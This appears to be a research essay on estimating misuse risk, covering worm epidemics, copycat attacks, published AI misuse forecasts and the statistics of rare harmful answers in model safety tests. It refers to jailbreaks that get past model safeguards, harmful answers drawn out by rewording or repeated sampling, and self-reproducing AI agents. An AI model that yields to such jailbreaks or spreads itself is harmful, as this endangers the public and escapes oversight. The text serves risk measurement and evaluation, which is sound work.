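If a machine stayed infected for an hour, $R$ would be about 250. In the standard model with $k = 1$, the chance that a single infected machine fails to start an epidemic is $1/R$, or 0.4%. If owners had repaired half of the vulnerable machines in advance, $R$ would have fallen to 125 and the number of victims would have fallen by about half, but the chance of failure would have risen only to 0.8%. For a worm like this, take-off is nearly certain once somebody releases a working copy. The uncertainty is about whether anybody will release one and how many machines will be vulnerable at the time. The frequency-and-size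 model handles both without any branching.

The Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Its growth slowed after about three minutes, mainly because its own traffic clogged the networks. Many sites were blocking that traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. It carried no destructive instructions, but the congestion caused cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

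Code Red was far slower, with a doubling time of 37 minutes, but it infected nearly five times as many machines. Moore and colleagues report an estimated cost of more than $2.6 billion for Code Red and its successors. A worm's growth rate is a poor predictor of its final size, which depends mostly on how many machines are vulnerable and when something stops the worm.

On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry worm, which locked files and demanded a ransom, affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. That evening, one security researcher stopped it from locking more machines by activating a "kill switch". According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 English hospital trusts, but only 34 were locked out of their devices. The other 46 had disruption without being locked out, in some cases because they had shut down their systems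 as a precaution. The English health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, although it was not the specific target.

A kill switch has no close counterpart in disease control, because it ends the harm from every copy at once. Most of the locked-out trusts were in two regions that the worm reached early in the day. The size of the event therefore depended on how soon one researcher acted, which no estimate of $R$ or $k$ would have helped to predict.

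NotPetya followed about six weeks later. Software updates gave less protection against it, since it could collect passwords on an unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones. The eight companies reported costs totaling about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that those companies' customers lost $7.3 billion, about four times as much, and call this estimate conservative. The losses were concentrated among customers with few other suppliers. Although the malware itself spread from computer to computer, the researchers found no significant effect on the customers' own customers, so multiplying the direct loss by about five would capture the economic damage.

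A worm from August 2026 shows how hard it can be to estimate $R$ even with a good record. ChainDrop spread through npm, a public registry from which programmers download ready-made packages of code. An attacker planted it in 11 packages, and it reached 433 others in under four hours (Likhith, 2026, *ChainDrop npm Worm*). The ratio of 433 to 11, about 39, isn't the reproduction number, because some of the 433 probably got the worm from each other. It is also unclear whether to count cases by package version (2,212), package (444) or organisation (more than a dozen). The count of versions is so high because the worm republished many old versions of the same packages (SecurityWeek, *Over 400 NPM Packages Infected in ChainDrop Supply Chain Attack*).

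Spread was very uneven whichever unit an analyst counts. Four publishers' collections accounted for 335 of the 433 packages, since one stolen login could expose everything its owner could publish. The registry began withdrawing infected versions about an hour after the first one appeared, and had restored all 11 original packages to safe versions by that evening. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that a worm from the same family turned up a month later in just four package releases. Related malware can evidently spread to hundreds of packages or hardly at all. This resembles the split between major and minor outbreaks, though two cases can't establish that malware follows that pattern.

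Attackers wrote the worms of 2001 to 2017 without modern AI, so the worms' history is evidence of how malware spreads but not of how much AI would add. AI agents that create other agents, the subject of *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, could also reproduce.

### Copycat attacks

Attacks can also reproduce without anything physical passing between them, if news of one prompts someone to attempt another.

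The best-known evidence concerns mass killings in the United States. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015) fitted a model in which each incident temporarily raises the chance of another above a background rate. They estimated that a mass killing with firearms leads to at least 0.30 further incidents on average, and a school shooting to at least 0.22. In both cases the increased risk lasted 13 days on average.

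Lankford and Tomek (2018) reached the opposite conclusion in *Mass Killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*. They tested whether the killings were more clustered in time than chance would produce and found no significant evidence of short-term contagion. Random events often cluster, so several attacks in one month are weak evidence of imitation. Even clustering beyond chance could have a shared cause, such as a political crisis, which a statistical model of the dates alone cannot distinguish from copying.

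The disagreement matters less here than it might seem, because an $R$ of 0.30 would not produce take-off. Each original killing would lead to a cluster of 1/(1 − 0.30), or about 1.4 killings on average, including the original, and every cluster would die out. Contagion would raise expected harm by 43% and make bad months more common. The record alone makes an $R$ well above 1 implausible. Mass killings with firearms happened about once a fortnight in those years, and if each had led to 1.5 more within a fortnight, there would have been tens of thousands a fortnight within a year.

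It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI misuse. Both studies looked for imitation over days or weeks, but somebody copying a technically difficult attack might need months or years. Imitation of methods could also be stronger than imitation of acts. If one criminal found a reliable way to get harmful help from an AI model and published it, hundreds of others could use it in the same week. Those attacks would share a cause rather than cause one another. The analyst would need to model how often such methods leak and how quickly companies block them, and an estimate of $R$ for mass killings would not help with that.

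### Four assumptions and four kinds of harm

The table compares each kind of harm with what an analyst would need to apply outbreak theory. Independence here means that the number of new cases one case causes doesn't affect the number another causes.

| | Reproduction | Independence | Natural threshold for "large" | Parameters that analysts can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and ordinary intrusions | Rare, with $R$ close to 0 | Doubtful, because criminals share tools and learn from failure | None known | Number of incidents and typical loss, roughly |
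| Release of a contagious pathogen | Yes | Reasonable in the first generations | Yes, if $R$ is well above 1 | $R$ and $k$ for known pathogens; the number of attacks only by judgement |
| Self-spreading malware | Yes, with $R$ possibly in the hundreds | Reasonable at first, then copies compete for the same machines | Sometimes, when a worm either fails early or reaches most vulnerable machines | Speed of growth after release; the number of releases hardly at all |
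| Copycat attacks | Disputed, with $R$ probably below 1 | Doubtful, because the same news can prompt several people | None known | For US mass killings, estimates of $R$ from about 0 to 0.3; for AI misuse, none |

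## What published estimates of AI misuse risk average together

Of three published estimates that cover AI misuse, only the one for cybercrime has a headline figure that is strictly an expected harm, although all three figures look like averages.

| | Harm covered | Headline figure | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemics started by lone attackers with AI help | 14,000 deaths a year | Apparently the median of many simulations |
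| Anterola and colleagues | Cybercrime added by a highly capable public model | $67.9 billion a year | Attempts × success rate × mean harm, added up over ten types of crime |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 24 AI risks, 2025–2030 | 3.49 out of 5 for weapons and cyberattacks | Mean score on a five-level scale |

### Three groups of possible attackers

Righetti's model leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person. It multiplies six inputs:

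- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release takes off (at least 10,000 deaths)
- the number of deaths if it does.

Before any help from AI, the first four inputs imply about a 1% chance of a release each year, with a 90% range from 0.1% to 8%.

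Righetti uses separate inputs for about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or technology degrees, and 200 million others. Multiplying the central inputs for each group attributes roughly 70% of the risk before AI to the PhD holders, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model. With AI help, people with science or technology degrees account for about 60% of the risk.

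The sevenfold rise in the chance of an epidemic combines a doubling of the risk from the PhD holders with a roughly twentyfold rise in the risk from everyone else. A company deciding who can use a model's most dangerous abilities would need the separate figures, because vetting that gives trained biologists access would prevent most of the increase but little of the original risk.

The inputs also reinforce each other. Righetti tested this for people with science or technology degrees. Raising only their laboratory success rate to 10% leaves the estimate below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only their willingness to attack, to one person in a million, leaves it below 33,000. Raising both takes it above 100,000. If AI makes an attack easier and people notice, both inputs could rise, so an analyst who varied them one at a time would underestimate the risk.

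### What a 20% chance of take-off combines

The 20% chance of take-off is an average over two possibilities. Righetti thinks there is about a 40% chance that the viruses within these attackers' reach could cause an epidemic at all. If they could, each release would have about a 40% chance of taking off. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%.

This matters when there is more than one release, because the formula $1 - q^m$ assumes that introductions succeed or fail independently. With a 16% chance for each, ten releases would have an 83% chance of starting at least one epidemic. That chance falls to 40% if we allow for the possibility that the viruses can't cause an epidemic, in which case all ten releases fail together. The expected number of epidemics is 1.6 either way, so this is another case in which the chance of a large event changes while the mean stays the same.

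At one release a century, the shared uncertainty barely affects a yearly figure. It would matter much more if AI made releases common.

The model also counts a release that kills fewer than 10,000 people as causing no deaths. This barely lowers the mean. If every failed release killed 100 people, expected deaths before AI would rise by less than one a year. But the chance of a large event could change a lot if the threshold is lower. California's law sets its threshold at 50 people killed or seriously injured, and some releases that fail to take off could still harm that many. The yearly chance of reaching that threshold could therefore be anywhere from 0.15% to about 1%.

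### Medians reported as expected deaths

Righetti's published figures for expected deaths are lower than the chance of an epidemic multiplied by its death toll. Before AI, a 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but the reported figure is 2,000. With AI help, the chance rises to 1.05%, which gives about 26,000, but the reported figure is 14,000.

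This is probably because Righetti reports medians. The model ran 100,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. The main chart marks the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the results, and Righetti elsewhere describes the figure of about 2,000 deaths a year as the median. The 2.5 million, however, looks like a mean. A lognormal distribution with Righetti's range for deaths in an epidemic, 100,000 to 10 million, has a mean of about 2.7 million and a median of 1 million. Multiplying 0.15% by 1 million gives 1,500, fairly close to the reported 2,000.

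The mean of the simulations must be higher than the median, because a few of them gave enormous tolls. A lognormal fit to the published range gives an idea of how much higher. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve lie 1.645 standard deviations on either side of its centre. Before AI, the range is 146 to 35,000 deaths a year, so the standard deviation on the log scale is

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(35{,}000 / 146)}{2 \times 1.645} \approx 1.67.$$

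The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which is 4.0 here. The mean is therefore about 8,000 deaths a year, four times the reported figure.

The table applies the same fit to all three of Righetti's scenarios. In the third, AI has a further capability that makes epidemics deadlier and more likely to take off. The fitted rows are approximations because the published medians and ranges don't match a lognormal distribution exactly.

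| | Before AI | AI helps with laboratory work and planning | AI has a further capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, as reported | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, fitted mean | 0.35% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Deaths if an epidemic takes off | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths per year, as reported | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |
| Expected deaths per year, fitted mean | 8,000 | 58,000 | 210,000 |

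The argument for minimising expected harm applies to the mean, so someone who accepts it should use the fitted figures or, better, the actual mean of the simulations. The main practical advantage of means is that they add up, which medians generally do not. The median for two routes to harm combined generally differs from the sum of their medians, and the increase due to AI generally differs from the gap between two medians.

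The choice affects Righetti's comparison with OpenAI's safety policy, which defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, using $8.75 million per life. The fitted means give about 50,000 additional deaths, worth about $440 billion. Both estimates meet the policy's threshold for deaths, but only the second clearly reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

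It is reasonable to publish the median as well, because the mean depends heavily on the few simulations with the worst outcomes, where the inputs are least certain. Adjusting those inputs hardly changes the median. However, labelling the median "expected deaths" is a problem because most readers will take it to be a mean.

The reported chance of an epidemic is also a median, but the correction is smaller. The fitted mean is about 2.3 times the reported chance before AI, compared with four times for deaths, because the estimate of deaths also includes uncertainty about how many people an epidemic would kill.

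The last two columns of the table show why a reader needs both figures. The further capability raises the reported chance of an epidemic by only about a quarter, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but nearly quadruples expected deaths, from 14,000 to 52,000. The chance alone might make the capability seem a minor concern. A reader who saw only expected deaths would recognise the danger but might conclude that epidemics had become four times as frequent, when most of the change comes from their size.

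### Agreement among reviewers

The six experts and five forecasters who reviewed Righetti's model read a draft of the reasoning and gave a low and a high value for each input. They then saw the result implied by their inputs and could give a different final answer if they disagreed with it. They also saw each other's answers and could revise their own.

| | Chance before AI | Chance with AI help | Deaths a year before AI | Deaths a year with AI help |
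|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The six experts | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

The reviewers' median estimate before AI is 2,000 deaths a year, the same as Righetti's. But their range is wider, from 100 to 68,000, so the same lognormal fit gives a higher mean. Their expected harm is about 14,000 deaths a year, almost twice Righetti's 8,000.

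In the experts' row, the estimated chance of an epidemic triples with AI help, but estimated deaths rise by only 40%. Taken literally, this would mean that epidemics started with AI help kill fewer than half as many people as those started without it. The mismatch more likely arises because each figure is a separate median. The expert with the median estimate for the chance of an epidemic may not have the median estimate for deaths, so the four medians together may not describe any one expert's view.

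The published ranges also leave out some of the disagreement among reviewers. The group's range for the chance of an epidemic with AI help, 0.1% to 3.3%, runs from the median of the reviewers' low values to the median of their high values. About half the reviewers therefore gave a high value of 3.3% or more. For some inputs, Righetti found reviewers whose ranges didn't overlap.

The reviewers were much less certain about expected deaths than about the chance of an epidemic. Their typical range spans about a factor of ten for the number of people who could carry out an attack, a factor of 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and a factor of 1,000 for expected deaths. This difference in certainty supports reporting the chance of an epidemic separately from expected deaths.

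In a larger survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about most of the same inputs without showing them Righetti's estimates. One question particularly relevant to outbreak theory was whether a virus within such attackers' reach could have a reproduction number above 1, the threshold for take-off, in today's population. According to Righetti, both the experts' and the forecasters' answers fell into two clusters, so the average lies between them, where few people's answers are. This split suggests that people disagree about a fact and that better evidence could show one side to be wrong, whereas agreement on the average would have suggested that take-off is a matter of chance.

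Some participants also seemed to misunderstand the question. A few who were almost certain the answer was yes cited past pandemics, although the viruses that caused them wouldn't necessarily cause another one today. Others were unsure whether to account for public health measures, as they were meant to. Righetti therefore gave the survey little weight on this point.

### The $67.9 billion estimate for cybercrime

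Anterola and colleagues estimate how much cybercrime a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add each year if anyone could use it. They start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this sum among ten types of crime and give each type a number of attempts, a success rate and a mean harm per success. They assume AI increases the number of attempts by 2% to 20%, depending on the type, and choose a success rate for the additional attempts.

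The table groups the ten types into five. The number of additional successes follows from their inputs.

| Type of crime | Mean harm per success | Additional successes per year | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $10,000–20,000 | 2.3 million | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud, and ransomware against smaller firms | $250,000–550,000 | 75,000 | $23.3 billion |
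| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $4 million | 4,500 | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks using unknown software flaws or a supplier's systems | $50–500 million | 1.6 | $0.24 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $3–10 billion | 0.0026 | $0.01 billion |

The first two rows make up 73% of the total. Anterola and colleagues warn that this annual total and California's $1 billion threshold for a single incident are different quantities.

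Only the last row of their inputs contains incidents that cost $1 billion or more, and there AI adds 0.0026 incidents a year, or about one every 380 years. The same model could therefore cause 68 times the amount of damage specified in the law every year and have only about a 0.3% yearly chance of causing an additional incident of the size the law describes.

The inputs for a world without AI imply about seven incidents a year that cost $1 billion or more, including at least one that costs $10 billion. That seems too many. NotPetya cost the eight companies in the study by Crosignani and colleagues, together with their customers, about $9 billion, and attacks on that scale don't happen every year. This is understandable, because Anterola and colleagues chose the ten sets of inputs to add up to $500 billion rather than estimating each one separately. The $500 billion also includes money that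 organisations spend on defence, but the model attributes all of it to successful attacks. A total can be roughly right even when the number and size of the incidents behind it are wrong, so it is a poor basis for estimating the chance of a large incident.

### Fixed harm per success

The figure of one additional billion-dollar incident every 380 years is calculated as if every successful attack of a given type causes exactly the mean harm. If losses vary around that mean, expected harm stays the same, but the chance of a large event can be very different.

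Suppose the loss from each of the 4,500 additional attacks on large firms follows a lognormal distribution with a mean of $4 million. If the standard deviation on the log scale is 1, the annual chance that at least one attack costs $1 billion or more is practically zero. If it is 2, the chance is about 32%. The expected harm is $18 billion in both cases, and the estimate provides no evidence for one standard deviation over the other.

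Harm per success also stays the same with and without AI. Anterola and colleagues' general formula would let AI make each attack more damaging, but in their main calculation AI changes only the number of attempts and the success rate. The calculation therefore leaves out one of the more worrying possibilities, that AI helps an attacker hit a thousand companies at once instead of one.

The estimate also counts only AI's benefits to attackers. If AI defences prevented half of the additional low-skill crime, the total would fall to about $43 billion, but the expected number of billion-dollar incidents would not change.

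Restricting access to vetted users, by contrast, reduces expected harm by more than it reduces the chance of a large event. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting would remove 99.9% of the additional harm from low-skill criminals but only 91% of the harm from state-level attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. Total additional harm would fall from $67.9 billion to $0.32 billion, a cut of more than 99%, while the frequency of additional billion-dollar incidents would fall by only 91%. The assumed percentages are not based on measurements, but the reasoning is plausible, and a company that judged its vetting by expected harm alone would overestimate the protection against the worst attacks.

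### A sevenfold disagreement about success rates

Most of the $67.9 billion does not depend on success at the simulated network attack on which Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold. In their calculation, a model that never completes the attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year. The total rises to $55.9 billion at GPT-5.5's success rate of 20% and to $67.9 billion at Mythos Preview's 60%, which is only about a third more than for a model that always fails.

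Anterola and colleagues discuss two estimates of the success rate of attacks on large firms. The first, which they use in the total, is the 60% from the simulated attack. They derive the second from SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which analyses nine attack scenarios and estimates the chance of passing each stage of a ransomware attack on a smaller company. They multiply these probabilities and get 8.4%, about a seventh of the first estimate.

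The two estimates measure somewhat different things. The simulated attack has a different goal from a ransomware attack, and every model in the test starts from the same foothold in the network. AI also seems to help most at different stages. Barrett and colleagues found the largest effect in the early stages of an attack, while models in the simulation mostly got stuck in later ones. A single success rate combines all the stages, so it can't show where a defender should concentrate.

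Replacing 60% with 8.4% would lower the total only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, because low-skill crime makes up most of the total. But the additional harm from attacks on large firms would fall by 86%, from $18 billion to $2.5 billion. Readers who saw only the total would see little sign of how much the disagreement matters for serious intrusions.

Anterola and colleagues report that only one of Barrett and colleagues' nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on a smaller company, has estimates of AI's effect from a panel of human experts.

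### A mean of severity levels

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers far more than misuse, but one of its 24 risks is the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons. The researchers surveyed experts in three rounds in late 2025 and showed them each other's answers between rounds. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. MIT FutureTech, the group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that led the study, defines the levels for ten categories of harm. Two of the categories are physical harm and financial loss:

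| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

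The study then gives each risk a mean severity out of 5. This appears to be the mean of the level numbers, weighted by the experts' points:

$$\text{mean severity} = 1p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5,$$

where $p_1$ to $p_5$ are the probabilities of the five levels.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, describes the five highest-scoring risks as having "the most severe expected harms". But a mean score is very different from an expected harm, because each step on the scale multiplies the financial loss by about 100. An expert who is certain of level 4 gives a score of 4, and so does one who thinks levels 3 and 5 are equally likely. If a typical level 4 loss is $1 billion, the first expert expects $1 billion of damage. The second expects at least $50 billion, because they see a 50% chance of a loss of $100 billion or more. Averaging the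 levels therefore gives much less weight to catastrophes than averaging the dollar losses would.

The scale also stops at 5. An event that kills 2 million people and one that kills everyone get the same score, so the mean can't reflect how bad the worst outcomes are.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the chance of a catastrophic outcome next to the mean for the five risks with the highest scores:

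| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The five means are almost identical, but the chances of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%. The order would also change if the researchers ranked risks by that chance. False information has the fifth-highest mean, but at least two risks outside the top five have a higher chance of catastrophe: AI systems that pursue unintended goals, at about 17%, and failures of governance, at about 14%. The higher mean for false information must come from more probability on the middle levels.

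The experts also scored the risks in a scenario where governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions. Mean severity fell by a similar amount for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe from competition between developers or states fell from about 17% to 7%, while the chance from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. The experts therefore expect precautions to cut the first chance by more than half and the second by less than half, a difference the mean severity scores don't show.

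### What counts as a catastrophe

The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks covers more outcomes than AI misuse killing a million people. MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that a risk reached in any category, so an expert could rate a risk as catastrophic because of a $100 billion loss, a global loss of privacy or the worldwide collapse of democracy, even if nobody died.

The researchers asked experts how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years. This wording leaves open whether the harm had to come from one event. If experts added up five years of losses, ordinary crime could count as a catastrophe. At the rate that Anterola and colleagues estimate, losses from additional cybercrime would pass $100 billion, the lower limit for a catastrophic loss, in the second year. As in profile A, almost all of that total would come from small incidents, each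 costing less than $10 million. The researchers met a version of this problem in pilot tests, where the lower limit was $10 billion. They raised it because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but the new scale has no level for a $50 billion loss.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* doesn't estimate a combined chance for the 18 risks that each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and it warns against inferring a high one. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. But they overlap, and one event could count under several of them. In the extreme case, where the same event would cause every catastrophe, the chance would be 21.5%, the highest for any single risk.

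Each percentage is the mean of the experts' probability estimates, and the experts disagreed most about catastrophes. For weapons and cyberattacks, the study gives a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. The interval describes how precisely the survey measured the panel's average opinion, so it can be narrow even when individual experts disagree widely.

Estimates from forecasting tournaments are much lower, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but the tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths, which is 800 times as high. Righetti's estimate of the risk with AI help is about 1% a year, or roughly 5% over five years, for only one kind of attack and a threshold of 10,000 deaths. These different definitions could explain much of the spread. Differences in who answered could also explain some of it, since *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that subject experts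 often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

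## Average scores in safety tests and rare harmful answers

Misuse tests measure what a model will do for someone who asks for harmful help, whereas capability tests, such as the simulated network attack, measure what it can do. In a misuse test, developers usually send the model a fixed set of harmful requests, grade the answers, and publish either the share of requests that drew a harmful answer or the mean grade. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

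### What the benchmarks average

*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, counts unsafe answers in each category of hazard. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It grades each answer separately on how far the answer legitimises harm and how far it enables harm, then uses a set of rules to convert the two grades into a verdict of violating or not violating. A count of violations gives the same weight to an answer that barely breaks the rules as to the worst answer in the test.

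StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests with its own grading method, keeps more detail. As *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) sets out, a second AI model judges whether each answer is a refusal ($r$ = 1 if so, 0 if not), how convincing it is ($c$, from 1 to 5) and how specific it is ($s$, from 1 to 5). The score is

$$S = (1 - r)\,\frac{c + s - 2}{8},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. Researchers commonly average it over all the requests.

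Suppose two models each answer 1,000 requests. The first gives 80 vague answers that score 0.125 each, the second gives 10 detailed answers that score 1 each, and both refuse everything else. Both have a mean score of 0.01. If any score above zero counts as a failure, the first model has eight times as many failures as the second. If only scores of 0.75 or more count, the first model has no failures and the second still has 10.

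The StrongREJECT score also does not measure the size of the harm, since a convincing and specific answer scores 1 whether the request concerns petty fraud or a biological weapon. *MME-Safety* (2026) rates severity from 0 to 10, but it rates the intent behind the request, not the answer. Everything from a single death to a global catastrophe falls between 7 and 10, so a mean on this scale has the same weakness as the mean severity levels in the MIT survey.

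The scale in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines severity and likelihood into four levels of harmfulness. In the published summary, an answer is "negligible" if its worst-case severity is low or if harm is extremely unlikely. It is "high" if its worst-case severity is high or if moderate or severe harm is very likely. An answer with a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe therefore fits both the lowest level and the highest.

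### A clean test and a billion queries

Suppose that one answer in 10 million is seriously harmful. The chance that a test of 10,000 answers contains none of them is

$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{10{,}000} \approx 99.9\%,$$

yet a billion queries would produce about 100. A test of that size with no harmful answers gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to 300,000 harmful answers in a billion queries. Testers would need about 30 million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one at the true rate.

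This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, which they usually don't. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) notes that its prompts, which annotators wrote to cover several types and levels of harm, can't show how common harm is in ordinary use. If one real query in 10,000 were a harmful request and the model complied with 1% of those, a billion queries would produce 1,000 harmful answers, rather than the 10 million calculated by applying the 1% to every query.

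OpenAI has tried to solve this problem by replaying real conversations with a new model before release. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations and compared the predicted rates of unwanted behaviour with the rates after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. But the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a million replayed conversations would have about a 10% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

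Even the correct rate gives only the expected number of harmful answers. An expected total of 100 could mean 100 unrelated lapses, or a 1% chance that somebody finds and shares a reliable jailbreak, which then produces 10,000 harmful answers.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model's output is normally partly random, so it can refuse a request many times and then comply. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) defines a hidden failure as a request that draws no harmful answer in the first five tries but at least one by the 25th. A request with a 5% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each try would be a hidden failure about half the time.

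In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without jailbreaks, to five small models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. They first took one answer per request, using the model's most likely word at each step, and then sampled 10,000 random answers per request. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one answer scoring 0.75 or more.

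| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one answer but not after 10,000.

The second column probably includes some mistakes by the AI judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one answer flagged as harmful even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. The differences between models suggest that judging errors don't account for all the flagged answers, but the highest percentages need checking by hand.

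Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the probability of answer $x$ under the original model and $q(x)$ its probability under the altered one, the estimate from $k$ answers is

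$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the original model's answers to a request are harmful, that half of the altered model's are, and that the altered model is 5,000 times as likely to give any particular harmful answer. Out of 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 would be harmful. Counting each of these as 1/5,000 gives a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have about a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

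Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But brute-force sampling can confirm an estimate only if a harmful answer appears among 10,000 ordinary ones, so it provides little evidence about much smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for a request to Phi-4.

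The probabilities also depend heavily on wording. The researchers had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that a user who phrases the request differently would get a safe answer.

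They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If a fraction $F(\tau)$ of requests draw a harmful answer with probability at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. This resembles the chance of a large event, except that a "large" event here is a request that often draws a harmful answer. The predictions were accurate, but the random split probably put versions of the same request in both parts, which made the task easier than predicting entirely new requests.

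The method needs access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish these for their best models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid this need by using a series of rising thresholds to estimate the probability of rare behaviour. If a tenth of answers pass the first threshold, and a tenth of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, 1 in 10,000 pass the fourth. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with artificially generated prompts, using as few as 200 evaluations, but in these two models they measured excessively long output, not harmful help. They warn that their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

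### Forecasting from the worst requests

Developers also need to know what will happen with far more requests than they can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test request draws the harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities, $p$, grows with the number of requests, and $-\log p$ shrinks by roughly the same factor each time that number increases tenfold.

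Suppose the highest probability is 1 in 100 million among 100 requests and 1 in a million among 1,000. Ignoring the minus sign, the base-10 logarithm has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, it reaches 4.5, or about 1 in 32,000, for 10,000 requests and about 3.4, or 1 in 2,400, for 100,000. The researchers fit this line to only the ten highest probabilities in the test.

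For misuse, they generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close.

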